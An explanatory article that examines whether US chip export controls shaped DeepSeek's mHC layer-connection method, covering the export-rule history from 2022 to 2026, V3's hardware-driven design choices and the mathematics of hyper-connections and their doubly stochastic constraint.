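# DeepSeek's mHC paper and the US chip export controls

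## Background: what the US restricts and what limits AI training

On 31 December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method called manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). It is a new way to connect the layers of a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. In January 2026 Bloomberg and other outlets attributed mHC to China's restricted access to chips from Nvidia, the American company whose processors most AI developers train on. Did those restrictions lead to this design?

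The claim that US export controls shaped mHC can be partly checked. If it is true, mHC should use sparingly something that the controls had made scarce for DeepSeek. An AI chip supplies several distinct resources, and the US has limited different ones in different years, so the check depends on what the rules limited, when they did so, and which chips DeepSeek had.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. The company publishes its models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. DeepSeek became well known abroad for two of them. V3, a general-purpose model, came out in December 2024. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, reasons at length before it answers.

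In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao, Deng and other DeepSeek engineers, including Liang, reported that the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and that the hardware's limits informed the model's design. They compared this with larger firms' clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The figure covers only V3, and DeepSeek has not published a count of all the chips it owns or rents.

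### What training a model uses up

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. During training, the model reads a vast amount of text and predicts each next token by assigning a probability to every candidate. The training loss measures the model's error. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the reported loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 10% probability would have a loss of about 2.3, and raising that probability to 20% would lower the loss to about 1.6. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

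The model is a stack of layers, 61 of them in V3. Each layer receives a list of numbers for each token, computes a change, and adds the change to what it received. The residual connection is the path that carries the input around the layer so it can be added to the output. This path lets a signal pass through dozens of layers intact, and each layer only has to learn a correction. mHC replaces the single path with several parallel ones, which gives the chips more numbers to store and move.

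Four resources limit AI training. The first is **arithmetic**, which is what people usually mean by computing power. Engineers count it in FLOPs, single operations on decimal numbers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion FLOPs per token. A chip that performs 300 trillion FLOPs a second, roughly the speed at which US controls began in 2022, could therefore train on at most 1,200 tokens a second, or about 900 words.

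**Memory capacity** is the amount of data a chip can hold in its fast memory. V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H800 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need nine chips. During training, the chips must also store intermediate results from every layer until the software has worked out how to adjust the weights. Zhao and colleagues cite estimates that the memory demands of language models grow by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%.

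**Memory bandwidth** is the speed at which a chip reads and writes its own memory, and even a chip with plenty of memory can be slow to access it. An H800 can do roughly 300 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. It multiplies large tables of numbers efficiently because it uses each number it fetches in many operations, but when it adds two long lists, it uses each number once and then waits for the next. A processor with a very high rated speed may therefore spend most of its time idle. Generating text has the same problem, and Zhao and colleagues name memory access as the main bottleneck.

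**Interconnect bandwidth** is the speed at which chips send data to one another. A model of V3's size doesn't fit on one chip, so it is split across several, which must exchange results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast the model could run if each chip passed about 6 megabytes per layer. Over network cards that carry 50 gigabytes a second, communication alone would limit the model to writing about 67 tokens a second. Over the links in Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which carry 900 gigabytes a second, the limit would be about 1,200. These are theoretical figures for running a finished model, but training also sends data between chips and can stall for the same reason.

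Engineers can trade these resources against one another to some extent. For example, software can discard an intermediate result and recompute it when needed, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic. A shortage of one resource may therefore show up in a design as extra use of another, which makes the effect of a restriction harder to infer from the finished model.

### The export controls, 2022 to January 2026

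Most of this history involves four Nvidia chips. All four belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and differ mainly in which resource Nvidia cut or added.

| Chip | Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, trillion operations per second | Memory capacity, gigabytes | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Links to other chips, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 990 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 |
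| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 990 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. It issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and the chip thresholds took effect two weeks later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export a chip to China if the chip met thresholds for both communication speed and computing speed. The communication threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions but excluding traffic to memory. For computing speed, BIS multiplied trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and set the threshold at 4,800. Examples in the rule are 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits (300 × 16 = 4,800) and 600 trillion at 8 bits. BIS would review most applications under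 a presumption of denial. It cited China's military modernization, weapons design and surveillance as its reasons for the rule.

The rule applied only to chips that exceeded both thresholds, so a designer could avoid the rule by keeping a chip below either one. Nvidia cut the H100's interconnect bandwidth from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 and sold the result in China as the H800. The A800 was an older chip, the A100, modified in the same way. Arithmetic speed and memory were unchanged. For about a year, Chinese laboratories that bought Nvidia's best legal chip gave up little besides interconnect bandwidth.

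The 2022 rule also restricted any chip bound for a supercomputer in China. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 probably breached that provision, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The institute was advocating tighter limits at the time, and its claim is its own interpretation of the rule, not a finding by BIS.

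In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap by no longer counting interconnect bandwidth when deciding which chips to restrict (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Nvidia had designed its China chips around that parameter, and BIS believed they could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". Under the new rule, a data-center chip needed a license if its arithmetic score was at least 4,800, or if the score was at least 1,600 and its performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) was at least 5.92. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many smaller modern chips. CSET notes that simply lowering the threshold to 1,600 would also have restricted gaming cards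 and discontinued products.

The H800 scores close to 16,000 on this scale, which put it far over the limit once its slow links no longer exempted it. Officials announcing the change said the new thresholds would catch both the A800 and the H800, Export Compliance Daily reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives 17 November 2023 as the effective date. It extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery. It did not cover chips already in the country, and CSET expected Chinese firms to rely on such stockpiles for a while. They could also still rent advanced chips from cloud companies abroad.

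Nvidia launched its next chip for China, the H20, in 2024. Because the 2023 test measured only arithmetic speed, Nvidia reduced that instead of link speed. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has more memory, faster memory and full-speed links. This makes it a poor chip for training a large model but a rather good one for running it, because text generation depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

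In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor in AI chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives as the reason that these stacks supply the "necessary memory capacity and bandwidth" for advanced AI models. The threshold is more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Exporters had to comply from 31 December. Nvidia continued to sell finished H20s, so the restriction mainly affected Chinese companies that build their own AI processors and need the stacks as a component, such as Huawei with its Ascend line. It affected laboratories like DeepSeek indirectly, through the quality and supply of Chinese-made AI processors.

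It did so for about three more months, until the US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the H20 now needed a license. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* quotes Nvidia as saying that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". This made interconnect speed a test again, eighteen months after BIS had dropped it. Nvidia (2025) reports a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter in which it still sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s.

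By late July, the administration had signaled as part of a trade truce that it might allow H20 sales after all, Fortune (2025) reported, and in August it granted licenses. In exchange, the US government would receive 15% of the revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Few sales followed, because Beijing in effect blocked the purchases from about the same month. In its annual report of February 2026, Nvidia put its H20 revenue under those licenses at about $60 million. So for most of 2025, before the mHC paper appeared at the end of the year, Chinese companies had hardly any lawful way to import new Nvidia chips for AI training, and by the autumn both governments were restricting these imports.

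On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced a larger concession, allowing Nvidia to ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and is commonly estimated to deliver about six times the performance of the H20. The approval did not cover Nvidia's newer generations, Blackwell and the coming Rubin, The National (2025) noted.

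The legal text followed on 15 January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), kept the license requirement but changed how BIS judges applications. BIS now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips that score below 21,000 on arithmetic and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The arithmetic ceiling is more than four times the old threshold of 4,800. Exporters must also report the other two resources, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, but the rule sets no ceiling for either.

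The conditions also cap the total computing power that a company can ship to China in a given product at half of what it has shipped to American customers in that product. Exports may not delay American orders. The applicant must show that military users will not get access, even remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment before it leaves.

The rule does not mention the 25% that the government collects through customs. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a parallel increase in tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds. Nvidia has its H200s made in Taiwan, but the testing requirement obliges it to bring them into the United States before they go to China, so the government can charge a tariff when they enter.

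China then held up the purchases. Officials had already asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders, according to Nusca's *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (2026). In the week of the BIS rule, Chinese customs authorities told their agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter the country, and officials summoned companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. One person quoted in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, which carried the Reuters report, called the wording "so severe that it is basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reason. Reuters raised two possible motives, protecting domestic chipmakers and gaining leverage in talks with Washington, but could confirm neither. Chinese companies wanted the chips and had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000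 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in inventory.

By the end of January, China had softened its position. It gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them and also approved purchases by DeepSeek, with conditions that regulators were still settling, according to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had not heard of any such approval, and as of its February report Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from H200 licenses. DeepSeek published mHC a month before its approval, so it cannot have used H200s bought under the new policy for that work.

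## 2023 to 2024: how the H800 shaped DeepSeek-V3

The best-documented link between an export rule and a DeepSeek design is in V3. Zhao and colleagues write that the H800's chip-to-chip links run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900 "for regulatory compliance", and they describe how DeepSeek worked within that limit. It avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting a model among chips. It wrote a training schedule, DualPipe, that lets chips compute while data travels between them. It also limited how many machines the model can send each token to, a method it calls node-limited routing.

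Of the three choices, only the routing cap is part of V3's structure, while the other two concern how engineers organize training. mHC also changes a model's structure, so the cap is the closest precedent among them.

### The model and its cluster

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s sat in 256 machines of eight chips each. Inside a machine, the chips exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. The H800's NVLink speed of 400 gigabytes a second counts both directions, so a chip can send 200 gigabytes a second, or about 160 in practice. Between machines, data travels over InfiniBand, a type of network for computing clusters. Each chip has a network card that can send 50 gigabytes a second, or about 40 in practice.

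V3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Of its 61 layers, 58 contain 256 sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them and picks eight for each token. One more expert in each of these layers handles every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, but the design creates a lot of traffic between chips. During training, DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so at each of these layers the chips had to send a token's list of 7,168 numbers to the chips that held its experts and then collect the results.

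According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours, about 54 days on the whole cluster. Preparing the model for long texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final stage, which tuned its answers, took 5,000. DeepSeek estimated the cost of all 2.788 million chip-hours at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The estimate excludes earlier research and trial runs.

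The cluster's network had room for 16,384 chips, but according to Zhao and colleagues "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over two thousand. They don't name the rules, though the November 2023 ban on H800 sales is an obvious candidate. If the network had been full and its chips equally busy, the main run would have taken about a week, so the limit on numbers may well have hindered DeepSeek more than the slow links did.

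### Avoiding tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights among several chips. Each chip computes part of each result, and the chips must combine their parts before the model can continue. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, says the method requires a great deal of communication between chips and advises keeping it within a single machine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, puts the traffic at about 188 megabytes per layer for a model with 70 billion weights on eight chips. Sending that much data takes 0.42 milliseconds at the H100's full one-way speed of 450 gigabytes a second, and 0.94 milliseconds on an H800.

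DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, so it had to fit more on each chip. It made room by recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them, and by keeping a running average of the weights in the machines' ordinary memory. This approach required a little extra arithmetic but saved interconnect bandwidth.

DeepSeek had a good reason to avoid tensor parallelism on slow links, but developers with fast links have avoided it too. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an MoE model trained without it on 512 Nvidia B200s, whose links run at 1,800 gigabytes a second. The comparison is imperfect because a B200 also has 192 gigabytes of memory, which makes tensor parallelism easier to do without. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model trained with tensor parallelism on H200s, which have full-speed links. Tensor parallelism would have slowed DeepSeek's training less on H100s,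 but DeepSeek might still have avoided it.

### DualPipe

DeepSeek used pipeline parallelism, which splits a model by depth, to divide V3's layers among 16 groups of chips that work like stations on an assembly line. Text goes forward through the groups to produce predictions, and then the calculation runs backward through them to work out how each weight contributed to the error. The last group is idle until the first text reaches it, and engineers call such idle periods bubbles.

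V3 had a worse problem. DeepSeek estimated that moving tokens between machines took about as long as the computation itself, so chips that did one after the other would have spent half their time waiting. DualPipe gives each chip two pieces of work at once, one going forward and one going backward. DeepSeek's engineers divided each piece into four steps:

1. attention, in which the model relates a token to earlier ones
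2. sending the tokens to their experts
3. the experts' own computation
4. collecting the results

They then scheduled the two pieces so that one computes while the other's data is in transit. Because computation and communication take about equally long, nearly all the communication happens during computation.

DualPipe also feeds text in from both ends of the pipeline, which shortens the bubbles. If a forward pass through one group takes one unit of time and a backward pass takes two, half of it for the weights, the formulas in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* give bubbles of 45 units under a standard schedule and 14 under DualPipe. An earlier schedule, ZB1P, already cuts them to 15, so on these assumptions DualPipe's main advantage is that it hides communication.

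DualPipe requires two copies of the model's weights, though according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the two-directional part later proved unnecessary. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units (about 15%) to move data, which left the fast arithmetic circuits in those units idle.

DeepSeek's published figures show roughly how well this worked. At 250 billion FLOPs per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours works out to 386 trillion FLOPs a second per chip. Zhao and colleagues measured 385. This is 39% of the H800's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, close to the 40% target in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The percentage somewhat overstates V3's efficiency, because much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process up to twice as fast. Even so, these figures give no sign that slow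 links crippled the training.

The export rule probably did not make DualPipe necessary, because an H100 cluster with the same InfiniBand network would have had much the same bottleneck. In the V3 report, DeepSeek attributes the heavy traffic to placing experts in different machines. That traffic depends above all on InfiniBand, and the H200 machines used for *K2-V2* have the same eight InfiniBand connections, at the same speed, as DeepSeek's. Zhao and colleagues present those connections as compensation for the H800's slower NVLink, but K2-V2's developer chose them too, despite having unrestricted chips.

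### Node-limited routing

The routing cap reduces the same traffic. If a token's eight experts sit in eight different machines, a chip has to send the token over InfiniBand eight times, which takes 8*t* if each transfer takes *t*. If two of the experts share a machine, one transfer is enough for both, because the receiving chip can pass the token to its neighbor over NVLink, which is about four times as fast. The InfiniBand transfers for a token whose experts sit in *M* machines therefore take *Mt*.

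DeepSeek put 32 of each layer's experts on each of the eight machines and limited *M* to four. For every token, the router adds up the two highest expert scores on each machine and keeps the four machines with the highest sums. It then picks the eight highest-scoring experts from the 128 on those machines. The model's routing therefore reflects how the cluster is wired, and an expert with a high score can be left out because the other experts on its machine scored poorly.

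One can calculate the time the cap saves from the paper's bandwidth figures. A token's 7,168 numbers, at 8 bits each, take up about 7 kilobytes. At InfiniBand's practical speed of 40 gigabytes a second, sending them takes 0.18 microseconds, which is the value of *t*.

| Transfer | Copies sent per token | Time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand, experts in eight machines | 8 | 1.43 |
| InfiniBand, experts chosen at random (average) | 5.3 | 0.95 |
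| InfiniBand, cap of four machines | 4 | 0.72 |
| NVLink on an H800 | at most 8 | 0.36 |
| NVLink on an H100 | at most 8 | 0.16 |

The last row assumes that an H100, like an H800, reaches 80% of its rated link speed. The cap halves the InfiniBand time compared with the worst case, and cuts it by about a quarter compared with a random choice of experts.

The two networks work at the same time, so the slower one determines how long communication takes. With the cap in place, InfiniBand is the slower one on both the H800 and the H100, and the cap would have saved an H100 cluster just as much time. Full-speed NVLink would have made passing tokens between neighboring GPUs even more worthwhile, since it would have been nine times as fast as InfiniBand instead of four.

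The H800's slower links reduce the number of experts a token can use before NVLink becomes the bottleneck. DeepSeek calculated this limit as an average of 3.2 experts per machine, or about 13 across four machines. The same calculation for an H100 gives about 29. The export rule therefore lowered the limit, but V3 stays below it with eight experts per token.

Zhao and colleagues say that they designed the routing together with the hardware, and the figures support this. But the hardware limit was mostly the ordinary gap between two kinds of network, which the H800 narrowed. The routing cap is also not essential to this kind of model. DeepSeek used a similar cap in V2 and removed it in V4, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, follows much of V3's layout, but its router has no expert groups, which an explanation from Kimi lists as one of four differences.

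### Choices with other motives

Several of V3's better-known features, including latent attention, save resources that the H800 had in full. When a language model generates text, it stores a record of every earlier token to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new one. Latent attention compresses that record to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the record takes up 9 gigabytes, compared with 66 for Llama. This saves memory capacity and bandwidth, so DeepSeek would have had the same reason to compress the record on unrestricted chips.

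The MoE design reduces the arithmetic needed for training. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training compute at about a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's 2,448 billion FLOPs per token. Any lab benefits from that saving, and MoE predates the export controls. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares V3's version with GShard, an MoE design from 2021.

Training with 8-bit numbers is similarly appealing because, compared with 16-bit numbers, it halves the memory each number takes up and in theory doubles the speed of the arithmetic. In DeepSeek's trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers. A.X K2's developers also trained with 8-bit numbers, on B200 chips that had not been slowed down to comply with export rules.

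In 8-bit training, DeepSeek had to work around a hardware limit that export controls did not cause. Hopper chips keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up 8-bit products, which led to errors of nearly 2% in a DeepSeek test. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the problem by moving the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 multiplications. The limit is part of the Hopper design, so a lab using H100s would have faced it too.

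The separation isn't perfect. DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers to halve the traffic to the experts, and it cites communication as the reason. It tried a logarithmic number format to compress the returning results, but dropped it because the conversion could add 50% to 100% to the communication time. A company limited by regulation to two thousand chips also has more reason than most to reduce the arithmetic it does. Nobody can tell from the finished model how much of that reduction came from the controls and how much DeepSeek would have made anyway.

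### Nvidia's reported help

Nvidia may have helped DeepSeek work out some of this. In a letter of 28 January, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, told the US commerce secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek "extensive technical support". Moolenaar based the letter on documents that Nvidia produced after the committee demanded answers from it about DeepSeek in April 2025. The documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, after the ban on H800 sales, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, published in The Standard.

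Moolenaar's evidence on V3 is thin. He cites Nvidia records to claim that Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek gain efficiency through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quotes what he calls internal reporting at Nvidia, that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Both phrases appear word for word in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, where DeepSeek describes its own work, so Nvidia's employees may have been repeating a published paper. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) still attributes the first phrase to Nvidia.

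In the letter, Moolenaar does not say that Nvidia worked on DualPipe, the routing, the 8-bit arithmetic or any other specific technique. He writes that Nvidia treated DeepSeek as a commercial partner deserving "standard technical support", which chipmakers give to many customers. The records may contain more than he quotes.

Nvidia's reply, as The Standard printed it, addressed the military but not the technical help. The company said that China has "more than enough domestic chips" for its military and that it would make no sense for the military to depend on American technology. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. In the V3 report, DeepSeek credits its own engineers with building the training software "from the ground up", which doesn't rule out advice from Nvidia.

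If Nvidia's help was substantial, V3 is a weaker example of a Chinese lab overcoming the controls by itself. Nvidia had slowed the H800 to satisfy the 2022 rule, and it would then have helped DeepSeek get around the slowdown.

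## September 2024 to December 2025: from hyper-connections to mHC

mHC is DeepSeek's repair of a design that another Chinese company, ByteDance, had published fifteen months earlier. ByteDance, which created TikTok, found that a language model learns faster if several parallel paths link its layers instead of one. DeepSeek found that the extra paths could destabilize the training of a larger model, and it added a mathematical constraint to prevent this. The instability comes from multiplying many matrices together, so it would appear on an unrestricted H100 just as it would on an H800.

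### The residual connection

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), a paper on image models, introduced the residual connection, which language models later adopted. As an equation, with the step number in parentheses, it is:

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

The list of numbers that reaches step l for one token is x(l), and F is the computation at that step. Each layer of a language model has two such steps: attention, and then a feed-forward network, which in an MoE model consists of the experts. A model with 30 layers therefore has 60 steps, and its final output is

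x(60) = x(0) + F(x(0)) + F(x(1)) + … + F(x(59))

The original x(0) is still there at the end, along with everything the steps have added to it. During training, the error signal travels back along the same path, so it can reach the earliest steps without passing through every F.

This works only if the path carries x through unchanged. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) considers what happens if each step multiplies x by some number before adding to it. With a factor of 1.1, the signal is about 304 times as large after 60 steps. With a factor of 0.9, less than 0.2% of it is left, and the error signal passed back through the network shrinks by the same amount.

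### ByteDance's hyper-connections

In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) at ByteDance tried to fix a weakness of the standard arrangement. In deep models, the inputs to neighboring layers tend to become very similar, so each additional layer contributes less. An older arrangement avoids this but weakens the error signal. Both arrangements set in advance how strongly a layer's input and output combine, and the researchers wanted the model to learn this instead.

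Their design, hyper-connections (HC), starts by copying x into *n* parallel streams, usually four. Three sets of learned weights then govern each step:

- **Read weights** combine the four streams into a single input for F, so F has no more work to do than before.
- **Write weights** set how much of F's output goes into each stream.
- **Mixing weights** form a 4×4 matrix that replaces each stream with a combination of all four before the output of F arrives.

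If X is the set of streams, *r* the read weights, *w* the write weights and A the mixing matrix, the step becomes

X(l+1) = A·X(l) + w·F(r·X(l))

That makes 4 + 4 + 16 = 24 weights per step. After the last step, the model adds the streams together. At the start of training, A leaves every stream unchanged and all the write weights are 1, which makes the network equivalent to an ordinary residual one. In the version that worked best, a small calculation adjusts the 24 weights for every token. This adds about 0.02% to the number of weights in a 7-billion-weight model.

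The most striking result came from an MoE model that has 7 billion weights and uses 1.3 billion of them per token. In a training run of 500 billion tokens, the version with four streams converged 1.8 times faster than the original, which means it would need only about 280 billion tokens to get as far as the original did in 500 billion. At the end of training, its loss was about 0.027 lower, and its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had risen from 41.8 to 47.8.

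ByteDance also varied the number of streams in a model with 1 billion weights. The ordinary model's loss on one set of test texts was 2.811. Learned weights with a single stream made the loss slightly worse, at 2.819, while two streams gave 2.802, four gave 2.781 and eight gave 2.778. Four streams gave nearly all of the benefit of eight, and DeepSeek later used four as well.

HC showed no sign of instability in these experiments. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model without experts, the loss spiked often in the ordinary version but never in the HC version.

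### The failure at 27 billion parameters

DeepSeek tried HC on a larger model, which Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe in *mHC*. It was an MoE model with 27 billion parameters (weights), 30 layers and a structure based on V3. Around step 12,000 of 50,000 in training, after some 63 billion tokens, the HC version's loss surged. The size of its error signal became erratic at about the same time.

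The engineers traced the problem to the mixing matrices. Each step's matrix multiplies the signal in turn, so the signal's overall growth depends on the product of all the matrices. To measure how much this product could enlarge a signal, they took its largest row sum for the forward direction and its largest column sum for the backward direction, ignoring minus signs. This gain is exactly 1 in an ordinary residual network, but it peaked at about 3,000 in the HC model. Growth averaging about 14% per step would reach that level after 60 steps.

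A small case with two streams shows the difference a constraint makes. Suppose the streams hold the values 3 and 1. One mixing matrix keeps 0.9 of each stream and adds 0.2 of the other:

- new first stream: 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9
- new second stream: 0.2 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5

Its rows and columns sum to 1.1. A second matrix keeps 0.9 and adds 0.1, so its rows and columns sum to 1, which makes it doubly stochastic. Leaving out whatever F adds, repeated mixing gives these values:

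| Steps | Unconstrained matrix (0.9 and 0.2) | Doubly stochastic matrix (0.9 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| 1 | 2.9 and 1.5 | 2.8 and 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.22 and 5.16 | 2.11 and 1.89 |
| 30 | 34.9 and 34.9 | 2.00 and 2.00 |
| 60 | 609 and 609 | 2.00 and 2.00 |

The first matrix raises the average from 2 to 609, and the second keeps it at 2. The second matrix also erases the difference between the streams, a side effect that became a main criticism in 2026.

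DeepSeek could have avoided the danger by not mixing the streams, but its tests suggested that mixing was the most valuable part of HC. Learned mixing weights alone lowered the loss by 0.022. Adding learned read weights brought the reduction to 0.025, and then adding learned write weights brought it to 0.027. ByteDance's results were consistent with this. When its researchers froze the read and mixing weights in the 1-billion-weight model, the loss rose from 2.781 to 2.802, which removed most of the improvement.

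### DeepSeek's constraint

mHC keeps the four streams and the mixing, but it requires every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic. The entries can't be negative, and each row and each column must sum to 1. Because of the row rule, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones and can't exceed the largest of them. Because of the column rule, the matrix passes on the whole of each old stream, so the total stays the same. The error signal passes through the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and the same limits apply to it.

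Ordinary training would soon break these rules because it adjusts each weight separately. DeepSeek therefore lets the model compute 16 raw numbers of any size for each token, then converts them with the 1967 Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. It first exponentiates every number, which makes them all positive. It then divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum, and DeepSeek repeats this for 20 rounds. Dividing the rows moves the column sums away from 1 again, but usually by less each round.

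Take a 2×2 matrix with the raw numbers 1.10 and 0 in the top row and 0 and 0.69 in the bottom row. Exponentiating them gives 3 and 1, and 1 and 2. The first two rounds go as follows:

| Stage | Top row | Bottom row | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After exponentiating | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Round 1, columns | 0.750, 0.333 | 0.250, 0.667 | 1.083, 0.917 | 1, 1 |
| Round 1, rows | 0.692, 0.308 | 0.273, 0.727 | 1, 1 | 0.965, 1.035 |
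| Round 2, columns | 0.717, 0.297 | 0.283, 0.703 | 1.015, 0.985 | 1, 1 |
| Round 2, rows | 0.707, 0.293 | 0.287, 0.713 | 1, 1 | 0.994, 1.006 |

After two rounds, the column sums are within 0.7% of 1. The matrix is converging to 0.710 on the diagonal and 0.290 off it. Each round shrinks the error about sixfold, so 20 rounds are more than enough here. Because each round rescales the rows last, any remaining error is in the columns.

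mHC changes the other weights too. It keeps read weights between 0 and 1 and write weights between 0 and 2, so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel out. It also calculates all 24 weights from the four streams together, whereas HC looks at each stream separately.

Xie and colleagues give three mathematical reasons for choosing doubly stochastic matrices:

1. **The norm is at most 1.** If one treats the values in the streams as the coordinates of an arrow, the matrix can't make the arrow longer.
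2. **The set is closed under multiplication.** The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic. If every step preserves the total and produces only weighted averages, so do 60 steps in a row.
3. **Each matrix is an average of permutations.** A permutation matrix only changes the order of the streams. The 2×2 matrix above is heading for a blend of 71% "leave the streams in place" and 29% "swap them".

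The first property follows from the last, because reordering an arrow's coordinates doesn't change its length, and an average of arrows of equal length can't be longer than they are. With a single stream, the only doubly stochastic matrix is the number 1, which gives back the ordinary residual connection.

In the 27-billion-parameter model, the constraint reduced the largest gain from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6. A perfect doubly stochastic matrix would give exactly 1, and Xie and colleagues attribute the excess to stopping after 20 rounds.

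### DeepSeek's experiments

DeepSeek trained MoE models of three sizes, all based on V3. It trained the larger ones on more text, roughly in proportion to their size. It also trained a second copy of the smallest on about 27 times as much text as the first, to see how the advantage changed over a longer run.

| | 3B | 9B | 27B | 3B, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters, billion | 2.97 | 9.18 | 27.0 | 2.97 |
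| Parameters used per token, billion | 0.61 | 1.66 | 4.14 | 0.61 |
| Layers | 12 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Training tokens, billion | 39.3 | 105 | 262 | 1,050 |

At 27 billion parameters, the model with mHC finished training with a loss 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's. That means it gave the right token about 2% more probability on average, for example 10.2% instead of 10%. The extra weights, which number about 15 million, or 0.05% of the model, can hardly explain the improvement. The relative advantage shrank only slightly from 3 to 27 billion parameters.

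The benchmark scores of the 27-billion-parameter models show a larger effect:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ordinary | HC | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | Reading with counting and arithmetic | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | School math word problems | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
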